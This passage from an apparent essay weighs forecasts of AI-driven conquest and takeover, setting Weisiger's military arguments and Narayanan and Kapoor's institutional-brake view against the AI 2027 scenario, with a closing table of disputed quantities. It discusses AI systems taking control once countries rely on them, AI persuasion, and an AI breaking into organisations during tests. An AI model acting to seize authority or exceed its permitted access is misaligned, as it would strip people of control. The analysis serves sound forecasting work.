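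Finally, military victory may not bring the political result the winner wants. The United States failed to create the governments it wanted in Iraq and Afghanistan, but not because it lacked military power. Weisiger doubts that any message, however well written, could persuade people to act against their core interests. If people suspected that friendly messages came from an enemy's AI, they might resist harder.

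Weisiger therefore does not dispute a high e. He expects g to be high, because opponents adapt, and he denies that superior skill on the battlefield leads quickly to a decisive advantage. But nearly all his arguments depend on the defenders knowing who their enemy is. In the *AI 2027* scenario, nobody mobilises, hides missiles or distrusts messages until it is too late. His analysis is a good reason to doubt that one country could use AGI to conquer the others within months, but a much weaker reason to doubt that AI systems could take control once every country relied on them.

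### Institutions as a brake

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI would transform society over decades, as electricity did. They expect institutions to slow almost everything down. Each stage of the process limits how fast it can go: new methods first have to become usable products, people have to decide to use them, and organisations and laws have to change.

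In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan argued that learning from the internet is over and that AI now has to learn by doing. In the formula, this would mean that s can't rise much further through reading and that f will decide the pace. His example is self-driving cars, which took decades because a car can't be allowed many crashes while it learns. His argument seems right for physically dangerous work. It fits less well where software can practise safely, such as in programming and mathematics, the fields where AI has improved fastest.

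Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's main argument is that an AI's power depends on what it is permitted to do. According to a 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, many limits on that power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, an AI doctor can't shorten a clinical trial by being cleverer if the law requires researchers to follow patients for three years.

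Software engineering offers some support. Narayanan observes that AI writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they release products only moderately faster and still need engineers. He expects people to keep the tasks that are hard to specify and so remain a bottleneck. Such a bottleneck could also slow AI research. Jaffe and Sherburn combined their results with an economic model of when AI progress could sustain itself. If AI did all the research, progress could sustain itself across most of the range that the model's creators consider plausible. If a third of research spending still went to human researchers, it could do so in only the upper half of that range at best.

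Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction has held up so far, since bots had only matched professional forecasters by the summer of 2026. The persuasion prediction looks more doubtful, because Claude persuaded people to donate about three times as much of their bonus as professional fundraisers did. But the donations were only a few pence to a good cause, and few donors would say they had acted against their own interests.

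Their position has moved somewhat. Their original essay hardly discussed AI that improves itself because, as the guide later explained, they thought outside limits would constrain AI anyway. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, July 2026) defends the framework "unless and until" something like self-improvement breaks the pattern. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announces an organisation that will measure progress towards self-improvement. They still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. They also see a widening gap between what AI can do when success is easy to check and what it can do when it isn't. In their first test of open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers AI agents had written.

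Slow institutions are a weaker defence against an adversary. A hospital has to choose to use an AI doctor, but an AI hacker can attack a company without the company's consent, as Claude did when it broke into organisations during tests. Slow adoption may even help the attacker, if it leaves defenders using outdated tools. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that an attacker who steals data is still a long way from running a country, which would require many people's cooperation. That is probably true, which would mean that institutions slow the later steps towards a decisive advantage much more than the first successful attack.

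### Which quantities are in dispute

People often treat all this as one argument about whether AI progress will be fast. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, usefully separates three claims: that AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world shortly afterwards. Someone can accept the first two and reject the third. The formula divides the disagreement more finely:

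| Forecasters | What they assume or dispute | What would count against them |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | e will rise very fast, and records or simulation will cover most of what experts know | AI does nearly all AI research, but still makes beginners' mistakes where feedback is slow |
| Weisiger | g is high in war, and military skill converts poorly into political control | An army led by AI keeps winning cheaply against a well-armed opponent that has had time to adapt |
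| Narayanan and Kapoor | s has stopped rising through reading, f is low in much of real life, and people will be slow to give AI authority | Governments and companies hand important decisions to AI within a year or two of its being able to make them |

The last entry in the table may be the hardest to forecast, because it depends on what people choose to do. A government that feared a rival's AI might give its own AI command of weapons or factories long before anyone had tested it properly. The system would then get its authority within weeks, even if it still needed many campaigns to learn to use it well.
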